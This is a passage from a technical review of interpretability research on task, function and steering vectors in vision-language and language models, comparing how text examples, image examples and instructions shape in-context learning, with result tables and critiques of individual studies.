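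A two-dimensional map of the hidden states at layer 23 shows the same agreement between text and images. The task vectors cluster by task whether the examples are text or images, although the colour and flavour tasks overlap. The hidden states of the words and pictures in the examples cluster by type of input. The model evidently represents words and pictures differently, and represents the task in a common form only at the colon.

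The colon is a text token in every run, even when all the examples are pictures. Luo and colleagues therefore never had to replace an image token's state with a text token's. The later layers only have to combine a familiar kind of state, at a familiar kind of position, with information from a picture. This makes the transfer less surprising, though it is still striking that text examples alone can produce the right state.

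### What six small tasks can support

The averages combine some clear successes with results no better than guessing. This table compares patched text examples with the score from always giving the most common answer in the examples:

| Task | Most common answer | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0% | 31% | 32% | 61% |
| Currency | 12% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| Latin name | 0% | 26% | 36% | 48% |
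| Young animal | 18% | 18% | 9% | 62% |
| Colour | 24% | 53% | 51% | 53% |
| Flavour | 31% | 31% | 36% | 39% |

On young animals, LLaVA-v1.5 only matches the baseline and Mantis-Fuyu falls below it. Scores on flavour are close to the baseline in every model. The results for capitals and Latin names are more convincing, because repeating a common answer scores zero there and all three models get at least a quarter of the answers right.

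The scoring checks only the first token of the answer, which matters most for the Latin names. A model that confused the grey wolf (*Canis lupus*) with the coyote (*Canis latrans*) would presumably get full credit. Still, the right first token is hard to produce by accident, and prompting and patching are scored the same way, so the scoring can't easily explain the difference between them.

Another weakness is that each task has its own kind of answer. Cities, currencies, Latin names and colours hardly overlap, so a vector that meant only "answer with a city" might be enough to turn a French flag into "Paris". The word lists fit this explanation about as well as they fit a vector for the relation "capital of". Separating the two would require tasks with the same inputs and the same kind of answer but different relations, such as a country's capital and its largest city. Luo and colleagues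 don't include such a pair. Their results show that text and images share some information that selects a task, but they may not share the whole mapping.

The models are also old and small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their successors are trained on many more prompts that mix text and images, so mixed prompts could well fail less often now, giving patching less of an advantage.

### Why text and images might share a representation

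Luo and colleagues say they have no definite explanation for why text and images share task vectors. The simplest explanation is that LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 inherited these vectors from the language models they started from. The high cosine similarities and the success of the language models' own vectors both support this.

Mantis-Fuyu is evidence that inheritance from a text-only language model does not fully explain the shared task vectors. It was not built from such a model, yet vectors from text examples also worked on images. However, it is only one early-fusion model, and its scores were modest. Text could also have shaped its task representations during joint training on text and images.

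Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, argue more generally that a model converts different kinds of input into a shared space in its middle layers, and that the main language of its training data shapes this space. When Llama-3 reads Chinese text, for example, the logit lens ranks the English translation of the next word above the Chinese word from about layer 17 until nearly the last layer. In Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, the pattern is reversed. BLOOM, whose training languages are more balanced, has no clear main language in its middle layers, but translations still have similar hidden states there.

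They found similar behaviour for pictures in LLaVA, and report that changing the shared space with one kind of input predictably affects outputs for another. Such a hub would explain why image examples in Idefics2 lead to "headquarters" and "currency". A model could inherit the hub from a language model or develop one during joint training.

Another explanation is that separately trained models may already represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) is that models become more alike as they grow, even if one learns from text and another from images, because they are all modelling the same world. If a language model and an image encoder are already similar, a simple connector might be enough to join them. *LatentLens* (2026) presents its success in interpreting image tokens inside frozen language models as further evidence of this similarity.

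The evidence for this convergence is weaker than it first appeared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores rise with model size even when there is nothing to find. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ are the representations of $n$ inputs in two unrelated models, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions. For standardised random data, the expected squared size of their cross-covariance $C$, a measure of how they vary together, is

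$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

The similarity score expected by chance isn't zero, and it grows as the models get wider. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models, which have more pairs of layers to compare, are also more likely to score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that the picture of a dog might go with the caption for a bridge, and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. Most of the convergence in overall geometry then disappears, but agreement about which items are neighbours remains. If the picture of a dog is near the picture of a wolf, the two captions also tend to be near each other, although the distances need not match. Chance has little effect on this measure. If each item has ten neighbours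 among 1,000 other items, two unrelated models would share 1% of them on average, whatever their width.

Researchers are still debating how to interpret these measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the overall and neighbour-based scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the competing claims use different layers, sample sizes and corrections. In the LLaMA-1 models, correcting the scores changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85.

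Even strong convergence would explain only part of what Luo and colleagues found. Two models can give every input the same nearest neighbours and still use completely different directions, so that a vector from one would be meaningless in the other. Patching works only if the directions match, so something in training has to align them, and language probably helps. In *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), a classifier that learned object categories from one kind of input worked on the other in the deepest layers of CLIP, which is trained on pictures and their captions. In DINO and MAE, which are trained on pictures without captions, it stayed close to chance. LLaVA-v1.5 uses CLIP as its image encoder, and Idefics2 uses a similar encoder called SigLIP, so both start with image representations that captions have already shaped.

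Text and images can share a task vector even if the model processes them with different components. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared text and image versions of five tasks, including counting and arithmetic, in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. For each version, the researchers looked for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that could account for at least 80% of the model's performance. On average, the text and image versions shared only 18% of these components.

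They then divided each set by position in the prompt. The components that process the picture or its text equivalent had almost no overlap, and swapping them between versions badly hurt performance. The components at the question overlapped by 12% and those at the last token by 38%, after a correction for chance. But swapping either group did little harm, so largely different components did equivalent work. This agrees with the map of hidden states in Idefics2, where pictures and words stay separate until the task vector forms. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) likewise describes the image features that enter a language model as nearly orthogonal to its text embeddings.

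### Concept vectors in newer models

Two studies from 2026 test transfer between text and images in newer models, but they use vectors for concepts rather than tasks. A vector for happiness can make a story or a picture happier, whereas a task vector has to make the model apply a particular mapping to a new input. The studies are a harder test in one respect, because they add vectors to the image tokens rather than only to a colon token.

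Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that each generate both text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 pairs of images edited in opposite ways. They added the resulting steering vector at various strengths while the model generated text or an image, and another model judged whether the output had changed in the intended direction.

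To measure transfer, they summarised the success rate over all strengths as an area under a curve (AUC). For images, the score is

$$\mathrm{Rec}_{\text{img}}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{text vector on images})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{image vector on images})}$$

and the score for text exchanges the two roles. A score of 1 means that the transferred vector steers as well as one from the same kind of input. In UniAR's middle layers, the average was 0.84 on images and 0.74 on text. Over all the models and layer ranges, some concepts transferred much better than others:

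| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Scores above 1 make the text vectors look stronger than they are, because the score divides by how well vectors from images steer images. That number was small in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where the AUC in the middle layers was 0.44 and 0.43, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Left and right hardly transferred, but neither kind of vector steered them well in most settings, so there was little effect to transfer.

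Some vectors for concepts that apply only to text or only to images had sensible effects on the other. In UniAR, a vector for formal rather than colloquial language made people in images wear more formal clothes. A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts that mentioned blur and expressed confusion. Zeng and colleagues describe these cases from sample outputs and don't give scores.

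The vectors can transfer even though text and images occupy different regions of the hidden space. Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates, the first for whether the input is text or an image and the second for its mood. A happy image is at (10, 1), a sad image at (10, −1), a happy sentence at (0, 1) and a sad sentence at (0, −1). The happy image is much closer to the sad image than to the happy sentence, but the difference between happy and sad is (0, 2) for both text and images. Adding the text vector to the sad image therefore gives the happy image. UniAR's hidden states look somewhat like this. In the middle layers, the gap between the average happy image and the average happy sentence is over ten times the gap between the average happy and sad images, yet the text and image vectors for emotion have a cosine similarity of 0.47.

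Text and image vectors can have similar effects even when their cosine similarity is much lower. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from stories and from pictures in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15–0.31. Yet when they were added to the image tokens while a model read a photograph of a face, both kinds made the model favour the chosen emotion over the other five, with similar strength. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In Qwen3-VL, this steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of faces on average, but the predicted gender for only 2%.

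Two vectors with a cosine similarity near 0.25 can have equal effects if only part of each vector matters. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.5 along the same useful direction, and their remainders are orthogonal to each other. Their cosine similarity is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but they push the model equally far in the useful direction. Xing and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-VL when they split each emotion vector into a part that lies in a subspace common to the three models and a remainder. The common part steered slightly better than the whole vector, and the remainder had very little effect. The same could be true of task vectors, so the text and image versions of a task might both make the model do it even if their cosine similarity is low.

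## Why image examples help less than text examples

In most of the tests by Luo and colleagues, image examples gave weaker task vectors than text examples did. The images may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that models learn less from images. A model can fail on a Greek flag because it doesn't recognise the flag, a problem it doesn't have with the word "Greece". A fair comparison needs the same examples and queries in both forms. Two groups built such pairs in 2026, and both found that images helped less than text. They and others have proposed several explanations, which are not very consistent with one another.

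### The odd one out, in words and in pictures

Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, use a task in which the model has to name the odd one out in a group of coloured shapes. Suppose that a picture shows three red circles, a red star and a grey circle. If shape counts, the answer is "star", and if colour counts, it is "grey". Only the answers in the examples reveal which rule applies. In the text version, a sentence lists the objects instead. These are the results on 1,000 queries, half for each rule:

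| Model | Text, no examples | Text, four examples | Images, no examples | Images, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 88.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 80.5% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% | 91.4% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 89.7% | 48.0% | 78.8% |

Without examples, a model that saw everything correctly and guessed the rule would be right half the time, and most of the scores are not far below that. The gap between text and images appears when the models are given examples. It is 25 points for the smaller Qwen model and 18 for the smaller Gemma, but only 4 for the larger Qwen and 11 for the larger Gemma. Some of the narrowing in Qwen comes from the larger model doing worse on text.

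Wang and Li sort the errors by the kind of word the model gives. Answering "star" when the examples were about colour counts as failing to recognise the task. Answering "blue" when the odd colour was grey counts as recognising the task but getting the answer wrong, for instance by picking the wrong object. Both kinds of error were more common with images than with text.

The errors about the rule are puzzling. If every answer in a prompt is a colour, the rule can hardly be about shape, and the answers are the same words in the text and image versions. A model could therefore infer the rule from the answers alone, so difficulty recognising what the images show can't fully explain why it picks the wrong rule more often when the examples are images.

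### What the query reads, and when

To find the cause, Wang and Li measured where each example's answer attends in its own image. In the middle layers, an answer such as "grey" attends mostly to the grey object. In later layers, its attention spreads out again. This happens whether or not the model answers the query correctly. The last token of the query barely attends to the example answers and the objects they refer to until the late layers. Wang and Li conclude that the model infers the task in the middle layers but no longer represents it reliably by the time the query's last token attends to the examples. They saw the same pattern on 50 questions about more realistic images.

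The attention patterns seem too weak to support this conclusion. Attention can link the word "grey" to a grey object even if the model hasn't inferred that colour is the rule. The information also doesn't have to disappear when the attention spreads out, because later layers add to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Patching could test this, but Wang and Li didn't try it. They also don't report the timing for the text version, where the query might attend to the examples just as late.

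Wang and Li ran one causal test, in which they forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the image tokens. Accuracy with four examples fell from 69.1% to 45.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 72.9% to 50.6% in Gemma-3-12B. (The 69.1% baseline differs from the 63.6% in the table, apparently because it comes from a separate set of 290 queries.) The models clearly need to attend to particular parts of the images. But as they describe it, the intervention wasn't limited to the examples or the middle layers, so it could have stopped the model from reading the query image. In Gemma-3-27B accuracy fell to zero, which suggests that the intervention broke the model.

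Their proposed fix makes the query look at the parts of the example images that the answers had picked out. It finds the layer where the answers' attention is most concentrated and then, in later layers, changes the last token's attention $a_j$ to each image token $j$:

$$\tilde a_j\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\lambda\,a_j & \text{if } b_j>1.5\,\bar b\\ a_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $b_j$ is the attention from the example's answer to the same token at the chosen layer, $\bar b$ is its average over the image, and $\lambda$ is 2 for most of the tasks. Across four models and four datasets, the gains ranged from 0 to 1.1 points. On a set of 290 queries, one point is about three questions. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried the fix on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 62.3% over 11 tasks with or without it. If the query's failure to attend to the examples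 accounted for most of a 25-point gap, a working fix should have raised scores more, but this fix may be a poor one.

### More tasks, and tasks with the rule stated

One task can't show how general the gap is. Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TwinICL*, built 38 tasks from rows of simple shapes, which the prompt either names or shows in an image. If the task is to pick the second shape, the answer to "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is "heart". The answers are text in both versions. With 16 examples, six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models scored 12 to 29 points lower on images than on text, and 20 points lower on average. The gap depends heavily on the kind of task:

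| Kind of task | Example | Text | Images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Name the second shape | 76% | 44% | 32 points |
| Transformation | Reverse the sequence | 37% | 12% | 25 points |
| Aggregation | Count the shapes | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| Relation | Say whether the first and last shapes match | 63% | 61% | 2 points |

On six of the ten relation tasks, the models did little better than guessing with either text or image examples, so the small gap on relations does not show that image examples work well. The figures may change, because Xue and colleagues had completed only a quarter of the planned runs for 17 of the tasks.

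Some individual results are hard to explain by poor vision. Gemma 4 31B could reverse a row of seven shapes in an image 87% of the time, which required reading all seven in the right order. When the task was to swap the first two shapes and leave the rest alone, it scored 2% on images and 78% on text. It could name the first or last of five shapes in an image about 99% of the time, but the second only 23% of the time, though it named the second almost every time with text. The model seems to default to simple rules when the examples are images, much as Gemma-2 2B defaulted to one rule on ambiguous text prompts.

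For other models, vision is clearly part of the problem. Xue and colleagues chose five tasks with large gaps and told two models the rule, so that they no longer had to infer it:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and query only | 100% | 81% | 98% | 45% |
| Rule and 16 inputs without answers | 100% | 66% | 97% | 55% |
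| Rule and 16 full examples | 100% | 93% | 98% | 70% |
| 16 full examples, no rule | 68% | 59% | 65% | 38% |

Qwen got fewer than half of the images right even when the prompt contained only the rule and the query. Extra images without answers made GPT-5.4 less accurate. Including the answers helped both models, even though the prompt already stated the rule.

The last two rows also show the effect of removing the rule, which lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 32 points on text and 34 on images, and Qwen's by 33 and 32. So on average, having to infer the task lowered accuracy about as much with images as with text. On individual tasks, however, the difference could be large. When the task was to find the most frequent of 11 shapes, removing the rule lowered Qwen's accuracy from 69% to 17% on images, but only from 97% to 96% on text.

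Xue and colleagues also closed the gap on these five tasks. They added captions that listed the shapes, told the model to learn the task from the examples, and let it reason before answering. Together, these changes raised accuracy on images to 100% for GPT-5.4 and 97% for Qwen. Captions alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 38% to 62%, close to its 65% on text, but a caption turns the image task back into a text task, so this gain doesn't show that Qwen had learned to use the images. GPT-5.4 provides better evidence that the gap isn't a fixed property of images, because reasoning alone, without captions, raised its accuracy on images to 99%, although it reached only 71% on text under the same conditions.

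### When examples make a model worse

So far, image examples have helped less than text examples, and they can even reduce accuracy. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Rostami (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-2B photos to sort into four classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. The model classified 94% of them correctly without examples, but only 38% with 64 correctly labelled examples. A single example reduced accuracy to 43%, so the length of the prompt can't be the main cause of the drop.

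After one example, the model had started copying that example's label, which it gave for 83% of the queries. Only a quarter of the queries belong to the example's class, so copying could be right for at most 25% of them. The other 17% of answers could raise the score to at most 42%. The model scored 43%, so nearly every answer that wasn't a copy must have been right, which means it could still recognise the photos. Rostami used only 25 to 40 queries per measurement, so small differences between scores mean little, but this drop is far too large to be chance.

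Rostami then separates two abilities by replacing the class names with arbitrary words, much as Pan and colleagues did with text. A model is robust if it keeps its accuracy on the real names as examples accumulate, and it learns if it beats the 25% expected from guessing on the arbitrary ones. A model can have either ability without the other. SmolVLM-2B fell only from 80% to 73% on the real names but never learned the arbitrary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned the arbitrary words, but its accuracy on the real names fell from 88% to 12% after four examples, then partly recovered. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 80% on the arbitrary words with 16 examples and kept most of its accuracy on the real names.

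Rostami attributes the collapse to examples that conflict with the model's priors. This doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the examples with real names had correct labels and so agreed with those priors. Copying the latest label is enough to explain the errors.

To look for the fault, Rostami trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, in different parts of Qwen2-VL-2B while keeping its original weights fixed. The next table gives accuracy on arbitrary labels with 16 examples:

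| Position of the adapter | Drawn shapes | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% |
| Connector between image encoder and language model | 91% | 69% |
| Early layers | 96% | 64% |
| Middle layers | 63% | 59% |
| Late layers | 8% | 23% |

The early and late adapters were about the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference. An adapter covering the connector and the early and middle layers was trained only on drawn shapes, yet it raised accuracy on photos from 34% to 71% and on pictures of clothing from 18% to 60%. This training must have taught the model something general about using examples. Late adapters also did worst in two other small models, though in Qwen2.5-VL-3B the late one still reached 59%, compared with 77% for the middle one.

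An early adapter can change what every later layer receives, so a repair in the early layers doesn't prove that the fault is there. The 8% is also suspicious because it is far below guessing. The late adapter probably changed the kind of answer the model gives. Rostami describes the training target as the arbitrary label in the formula but as the true class name in the account of the experiment. If the target was the true class name, a late adapter could learn to give real names, which would score close to zero on this test.

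Rostami also tested a task vector made from image examples, taking the difference between the model's hidden states with and without the examples and adding it to a prompt that had none. Accuracy on the photos was 29%, barely above guessing. Perhaps this model never forms a usable vector from image examples, although a badly chosen layer or strength could produce the same result. Rostami did not run a text version of any of these tests, so the low accuracy may not be specific to images.

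### Training on rules that only the images show

Shabtay and colleagues think the cause is a lack of practice. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on two tasks whose examples show an arithmetic operation, one using two numbers and the other a clock face. The model was right 99.8% of the time when everything was written as text, and it did equally well when it transcribed the images before answering. When it answered directly from the images, it scored 78.3% with a question that hinted at the task, such as "What is the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number?", and 44.8% with a generic instruction.

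So the model can read these images and infer the rule from text, but it struggles to do both at once. Shabtay and colleagues suggest that models get little practice at this in training. Ordinary text contains sequences of examples followed by a new case and its answer, but similar sequences with images are probably missing from the training data. Tanaka, Nishimura and colleagues argue in *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) that ignoring the images may even be the best policy when they only repeat the text, but here the rule could be inferred only from the images.

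They then trained three models on 23,578 prompts whose text never states the rule. The prompts came from five sources, including shape puzzles and arithmetic with numbers on triangles. Average accuracy on 11 other tasks rose by 15.1 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, 8.1 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and 18.0 in Granite-Vision-4.1-4B. On five of those tasks, the trained Qwen model scored 76.2%, about the same as Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model overall.

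Training prompts seem to help more when they hide the rule. When Shabtay and colleagues wrote the rule into the same prompts, Qwen's gain on the five tasks with four examples was 12.3 points, down from 22.0. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5-13B on its original instruction data with their prompts mixed in, and its accuracy rose from 18.9% to 39.7%. Mixing in the same number of ordinary conversations about several images raised it only to 21.5%, so showing a model more images at once is not enough.

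A variant of the method hid some of the examples' labels during training to make the model rely more on the images. The model attended more to the example images in its late layers, but Qwen's average accuracy was 77.4%, the same as without hiding labels. More attention to the images doesn't necessarily improve the answers, which may be why Wang and Li's fix achieved so little.

### When image examples do help

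Image examples can be very useful when a model can already do the task but relies on what it learned in training instead of the picture. For example, a model will often answer "two" when asked how many legs are visible on a peacock drawn with three. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited pictures in this way for five tasks, including counting legs and naming colours. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on the edited pictures by 27.2 points in Qwen3-VL 235B and 15.1 points in the 32B model. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, so the examples did more than teach the format of the answer.

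Wang and colleagues also looked for image tokens that suggest the habitual answer, such as those that decode to "peacock" rather than "leg". With examples in the prompt, the model attended less to these tokens and more to those that support the right answer. Blocking the misleading tokens in a prompt without examples raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy by 14.2 points on counting and 15.0 on colours. Blocking the same number of random tokens worked less well on all five tasks. These blocking results are better evidence than attention alone, and they suggest that the model had the right information but was relying on the misleading tokens.

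The results don't contradict the gap between text and images, because there was no text version to compare them with. The task was also easier than inferring an unknown rule. The question specifies counting the visible legs, so the model only has to count instead of relying on prior knowledge about peacocks, which is closer to task retrieval than to task learning. When the underlying skill was weak, the examples did not reliably help. On drawings of 8 to 16 simple shapes, they improved counting for some numbers and made it worse for others.

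Model size may partly explain the contrast with Qwen2-VL-2B's collapse. The gains were smaller in the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, and examples lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 11.5 points on edited pictures of objects facing unusual directions. But size can't be the only factor, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapsed too.

### Where the fault lies

Studies disagree about why image examples help less than text examples. Wang and Li think the middle layers work out the task, but the model then fails to apply it to the query. Rostami thinks the connector and the early and middle layers never properly combine the examples. The two explanations conflict if they describe the same model, but each may be right about a different one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the largest gap in Wang and Li's study, learned arbitrary labels for drawn shapes perfectly from eight examples in Rostami's tests. Rostami's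 explanation may therefore apply to a model that can't use image examples at all, and Wang and Li's to a model that uses them imperfectly.

Shabtay and colleagues and Xue and colleagues disagree about how much of the problem comes from vision, and neither group traces it to particular layers. In one study, transcribing the images solved the problem almost completely, while in the other, a model given the rule still failed on more than half of the single images. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since reading two numbers is easier than keeping seven shapes in order. Park and colleagues found image-retrieval heads, which suggests that a model can locate the right picture in a prompt, but that is only one of the steps in using image examples.

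A task-vector experiment could help explain why image examples help less than text examples. Luo and colleagues found that patching a task vector from text examples into an image query works better than putting the examples in the prompt before the query. This suggests that a prompt can contain information about the task that the model doesn't use in its answer. Using the paired tasks from Xue and colleagues, a researcher could take one vector from the text examples and another from the matching images, then patch each into the same image query. If both worked equally well, the problem would be in how the model uses the task after inferring it. If only the text vector worked, the model would be failing to extract the task from the images.

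## Whether instructions and examples produce the same representation

A prompt made of text or image examples gives a series of solved cases followed by a new one, whereas an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" gives no solved cases. A model may answer "Cairo" for Egypt after either kind of prompt, but it doesn't necessarily represent the task the same way both times. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and compared them.

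### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues changed one step in the method of Todd and colleagues, which scores attention heads on prompts with shuffled answers. Because an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they replaced each instruction with uninformative text of about the same length and probability under the model. The replacements were nonsense tokens, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks.

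The researchers tested 12 models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 50 tasks, nearly all of which came from Todd and colleagues. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote instructions for each task after seeing examples of it, and the researchers kept the five instructions that worked best for each model and task. Each function vector combined the outputs of 20 attention heads.

Before any injection, the two kinds of prompt gave similar accuracy in the four models that the study concentrates on:

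| Model | Ten examples | Instruction | Ten shuffled examples | Query only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 79% | 83% | 19% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 77% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 85% | 18% | 8% |

Davidson and colleagues injected the example vectors into prompts with shuffled examples and the instruction vectors into prompts with only the query. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%, still well below the accuracy with the instruction itself. The example vectors reached higher accuracy, but their test was easier because shuffled examples still show the format of the answer. When the researchers swapped the two settings, accuracy fell for both kinds of vector, and it fell more for the instruction vectors.

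Injecting both vectors together worked better than injecting either alone in three of the four models. The exception was the base Llama-3.1-8B, where the chosen layer seems to have suited the instruction vector badly. Each vector may contain something the other lacks, but at least part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention, because Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models. The advantage of two different vectors was clearer when the researchers chose the best layers for each model.

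### Heads from one prompt, activations from the other

The lists of the top 20 heads for instruction prompts and for example prompts shared seven heads in both 3-billion-parameter models and four in both 8-billion-parameter models. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the lists are mostly different but clearly related.

The crossed test takes the list of heads from one kind of prompt and their mean outputs from the other. For instance, a vector built from instruction heads and example activations is

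$$v=\sum_{(l,k)\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{instructions}}}\bar a_k^{\,l}(\text{examples})$$

Both crossed vectors gave lower accuracy than the ordinary ones. Accuracy usually fell less with instruction heads and example activations than with example heads and instruction activations, but not when the researchers tested base models on shuffled examples. Control vectors from the heads with the least effect did no better than no vector.

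Davidson and colleagues explain the asymmetry by measuring how much each list of heads matters in the other kind of prompt. These are the average effects of one head, in percentage points of probability:

| Model | Example heads, example prompts | Instruction heads, example prompts | Example heads, instruction prompts | Instruction heads, instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
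| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Instruction heads have a larger effect in example prompts than example heads have in instruction prompts. The paper concludes that inferring a task from instructions uses heads that play a minor part in inferring it from examples, while the reverse is less true.

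This conclusion depends on comparing raw effects, and the top heads have larger effects in example prompts anyway. In example prompts, instruction heads have 16–25% of the effect that example heads have, while in instruction prompts, example heads have 28–50% of the effect that instruction heads have, so the asymmetry is reversed when effects are measured relative to each prompt type's own heads. Davidson and colleagues point out that the median head has a larger effect in instruction prompts, but the median effect is close to zero in both cases, so it is weak evidence about the top heads. The accuracy results have a similar problem, because the better crossed vector uses example activations, which may be stronger whichever heads they come from.

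Instruction tuning, which further trains a base model to follow instructions, did not change the number of shared heads. The other instruction heads were, on average, several layers deeper than the example heads in the base models, but at almost the same depth in the tuned models. Instruction vectors also worked better in tuned models. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a model after each stage of training, the vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, but hardly at all after the final reinforcement learning.

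Some base models were poor at forming an instruction vector but could use one from a tuned model. When Davidson and colleagues injected these vectors, three base models came close to the tuned models' accuracy, although the Llama 3.2 models gained little or nothing. So tuning may partly teach a model to turn an instruction into a task representation that its later layers could already use.

### Three meanings of "the same"

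Luo and colleagues describe the task vector as invariant to format, because vectors from instructions worked on images about as well as vectors from examples. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples don't produce a common representation. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because "the same representation" could mean that the vectors point in a similar direction, that they have the same effect on the answer, or that the same attention heads produce them.

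As with the emotion vectors from text and images, two vectors can have the same effect without pointing the same way. Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates, and that the later layers use the first to decide whether to name a capital and ignore the second. The example vector is $e=(1,1)$ and the instruction vector is $i=(1,-1)$. They are at right angles, but both add 1 to the coordinate that matters:

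$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}e=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}i=1,\qquad e\cdot i=1-1=0$$

Adding both gives (2, 0), and adding $e$ twice gives (2, 2), so the effect is 2 either way. This could explain the result of the control that added a vector twice. Vectors with similar directions can also have different effects. For example, (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but opposite effects on the model.

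Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general form of this argument. For small changes, adding $v$ to a hidden state changes the output by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. If $Jv_0=0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. In two models, they used two methods to extract vectors for traits such as formality. The vectors from the two methods had similar effects, although their cosine similarities were between −0.54 and 0.32. The pair at −0.54 is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Its vectors point partly in opposite directions, so if they change the sentiment of a text equally, perhaps neither changes it much.

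*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence from 12 tasks, six models and eight wordings of each prompt. Vectors that worked with one wording mostly worked with the others. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two wordings' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred. However, every wording named the task, as in "The opposite of big is", so the vector may only have had to strengthen a task that the prompt already stated.

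Two steering vectors with similar average effects may still work on different inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors from different types of prompt tended to succeed on the same datasets, but not always on the same inputs. For vectors from five-shot prompts, success on individual inputs was negatively correlated with the success of vectors from many other prompt types.

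The same heads can also produce different directions. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice examples were nearly orthogonal, but when they patched head outputs from one format into the other, the same function-vector heads still mattered most. None of their prompts used instructions in place of examples, but the result shows that finding shared heads isn't enough to conclude that the vectors are alike.

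Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for a shared representation in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They applied the logit lens to each attention head's output and looked for words that describe the task, such as "city" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. They called a head a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its top ten words was on a list for the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads on average over 17 tasks.

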